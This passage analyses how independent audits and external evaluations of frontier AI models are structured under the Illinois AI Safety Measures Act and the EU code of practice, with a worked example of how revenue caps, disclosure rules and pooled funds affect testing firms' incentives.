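Illinois has made outside audits compulsory, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique compared with the laws of California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

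The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's result may not affect whether it is paid or how much. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists.

The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest". Shares would surely count, so Anthropic's stake in Goodfire should prevent it from hiring Goodfire as its auditor, though OpenAI could hire Goodfire. Zico Kolter's positions at Gray Swan and the OpenAI Foundation are harder to classify, because a shared director doesn't necessarily give either organization a financial interest in the other. It is also unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The audit provisions contain no express ban on auditors providing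 other services, no cap on income from one client, and no rotation or cooling-off period. However, the audit report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk and with its own published safety framework. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer writes the framework and sets its danger thresholds, so a company with undemanding thresholds might pass. The list of required contents doesn't oblige the auditor to attack a model or rerun a capability test, so an Illinois audit won't replace the work of firms such as Irregular, though it may examine whether a developer used such firms as promised.

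Publication requirements are stronger than under the 2025 contract excerpts from OpenAI. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer therefore can't simply withhold an unfavourable conclusion, but it does make the redactions. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

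The auditor has no express right to publish its own version or to tell readers that a redaction changed the meaning, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements on it. But the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that summarized a failed audit as a pass would probably break that rule. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so readers misled by a summary couldn't sue under it.

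### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI covers testing of the model itself. Companies that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The developer has to find those evaluators, so it chooses them, and it presumably pays them unless they refuse the money. Their fee and their freedom to publish probably depend on the contract, as they do in voluntary testing.

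The code requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but the code doesn't specify what each involves.

Charnock and colleagues, in their own interpretation, associate best practice with black-box access, in which the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. The state of the art would add some of the model's internal data, and the more innovative level would let the evaluator inspect the model fully and retrain it. The same evaluator could get very different results at different levels. If a developer can choose both the evaluator and a lenient reading of "appropriate", calling the evaluation "independent" doesn't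 guarantee that it is thorough.

The time evaluators get with a model also varies. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Charnock and colleagues' longest category for access time is more than 20 business days. In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it has already built, but with a month it can also write new tests after seeing something odd and rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

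### One firm under three rules

Suppose a testing firm gets $6 million of its $20 million revenue from one developer. The developer spends $4 million on tests it cites in system cards and $2 million on private red-teaming for its engineers. As in the earlier example, a harsh public report lowers the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, and the firm would lose $6 million if a soft report were exposed. If all $6 million is up for renewal, a harsh report costs the firm an expected $1.2 million.

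A disclosure rule would make a firm state, for example, that 30% of its revenue comes from the developer. The firm's income and incentives would stay the same unless the disclosure led others to check its work more closely.

Under a 15% cap, the firm could keep only about $2.47 million of the developer's $6 million if it found no other work. Its total revenue would fall along with the developer's payment x, which could be no more than 15% of (14 + x), in millions of dollars. The firm would lose about $3.53 million, or nearly 18% of its revenue. If it found $3 million of work elsewhere, it could keep $3 million from the developer. To keep the full $6 million, it would have to raise its income from other clients from $14 million to $34 million, bringing total revenue to $40 million.

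A pooled fund might take over paying for the $4 million of public testing and assign the firm the same amount of work. The developer would still buy $2 million of private red-teaming directly and could threaten to stop. A ban on other services would remove that income.

| Rule | Paid directly by the developer | Share of revenue | Expected cost of a harsh report | A soft report pays if the chance of exposure is below |
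|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | 30% | $1.2 million | 20% |
| Disclosure | $6 million | 30% | $1.2 million | 20% |
| 15% cap, lost work not replaced | $2.47 million | 15% | $0.49 million | 8.2% |
| Pooled fund for public tests | $2 million | 10% | $0.4 million | 6.7% |
| Pooled fund and a ban on other services | Nothing | 0% | Nothing | Never |

On these figures, the cap has almost as much effect as the fund, but the developer can still choose another firm. The cap also applies to each client separately, so the firm could earn 15% of its income from each of five developers and depend on the industry for 75%.

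The last row of the table covers only pressure from the developer. The firm would now depend on the fund for more than a fifth of its income, and it could lose work on every developer's models at once if it displeased the administrator. An administrator that repeats tests and drops inaccurate firms gives firms a reason to be careful, but one that mainly wants quick reports and few complaints could encourage the same leniency as before.

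### Fewer testers, slower tests and lost knowledge

Stricter rules reduce the number of people who can do the work. Suppose there are 300 qualified testers, of whom 20% own shares in the developer or have a close relative who does, 15% have recently left it, and 25% work for firms that sell it something else. If those groups overlap only by chance, rules that exclude all three leave 300 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 153 people. The actual percentages are unknown, but former employees and security consultants are the people likely to have the necessary skills.

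An income cap would be hardest on new firms. A start-up's first client supplies 100% of its revenue, so a strict 15% cap would prevent the start-up from taking the contract, while the cap might never affect a global consultancy. Legislators could exempt small firms for a few years, but that would leave the most dependent testers outside the cap. Illinois faces a related shortage of audit expertise. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise for the state's audits.

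Having a fund assign evaluators would take time. If bidding took three weeks, security checks one and testing four, the results would arrive after eight weeks, about when a leading developer releases its next model. The fund could avoid much of this delay by appointing evaluators a year ahead and clearing their staff before a model was ready. Continuous embedded assessments, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* prefers to occasional visits, would also avoid a new round of bidding for each release.

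Rotating evaluators would reduce that continuity. Evaluators who know a developer's systems can investigate an incident sooner, while a new team has to learn where the records are and which earlier fixes failed. Replacing part of the team each year would preserve more of this knowledge than changing the whole firm. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors hadn't made their reports reliable, so rotation seems a poor substitute for taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.
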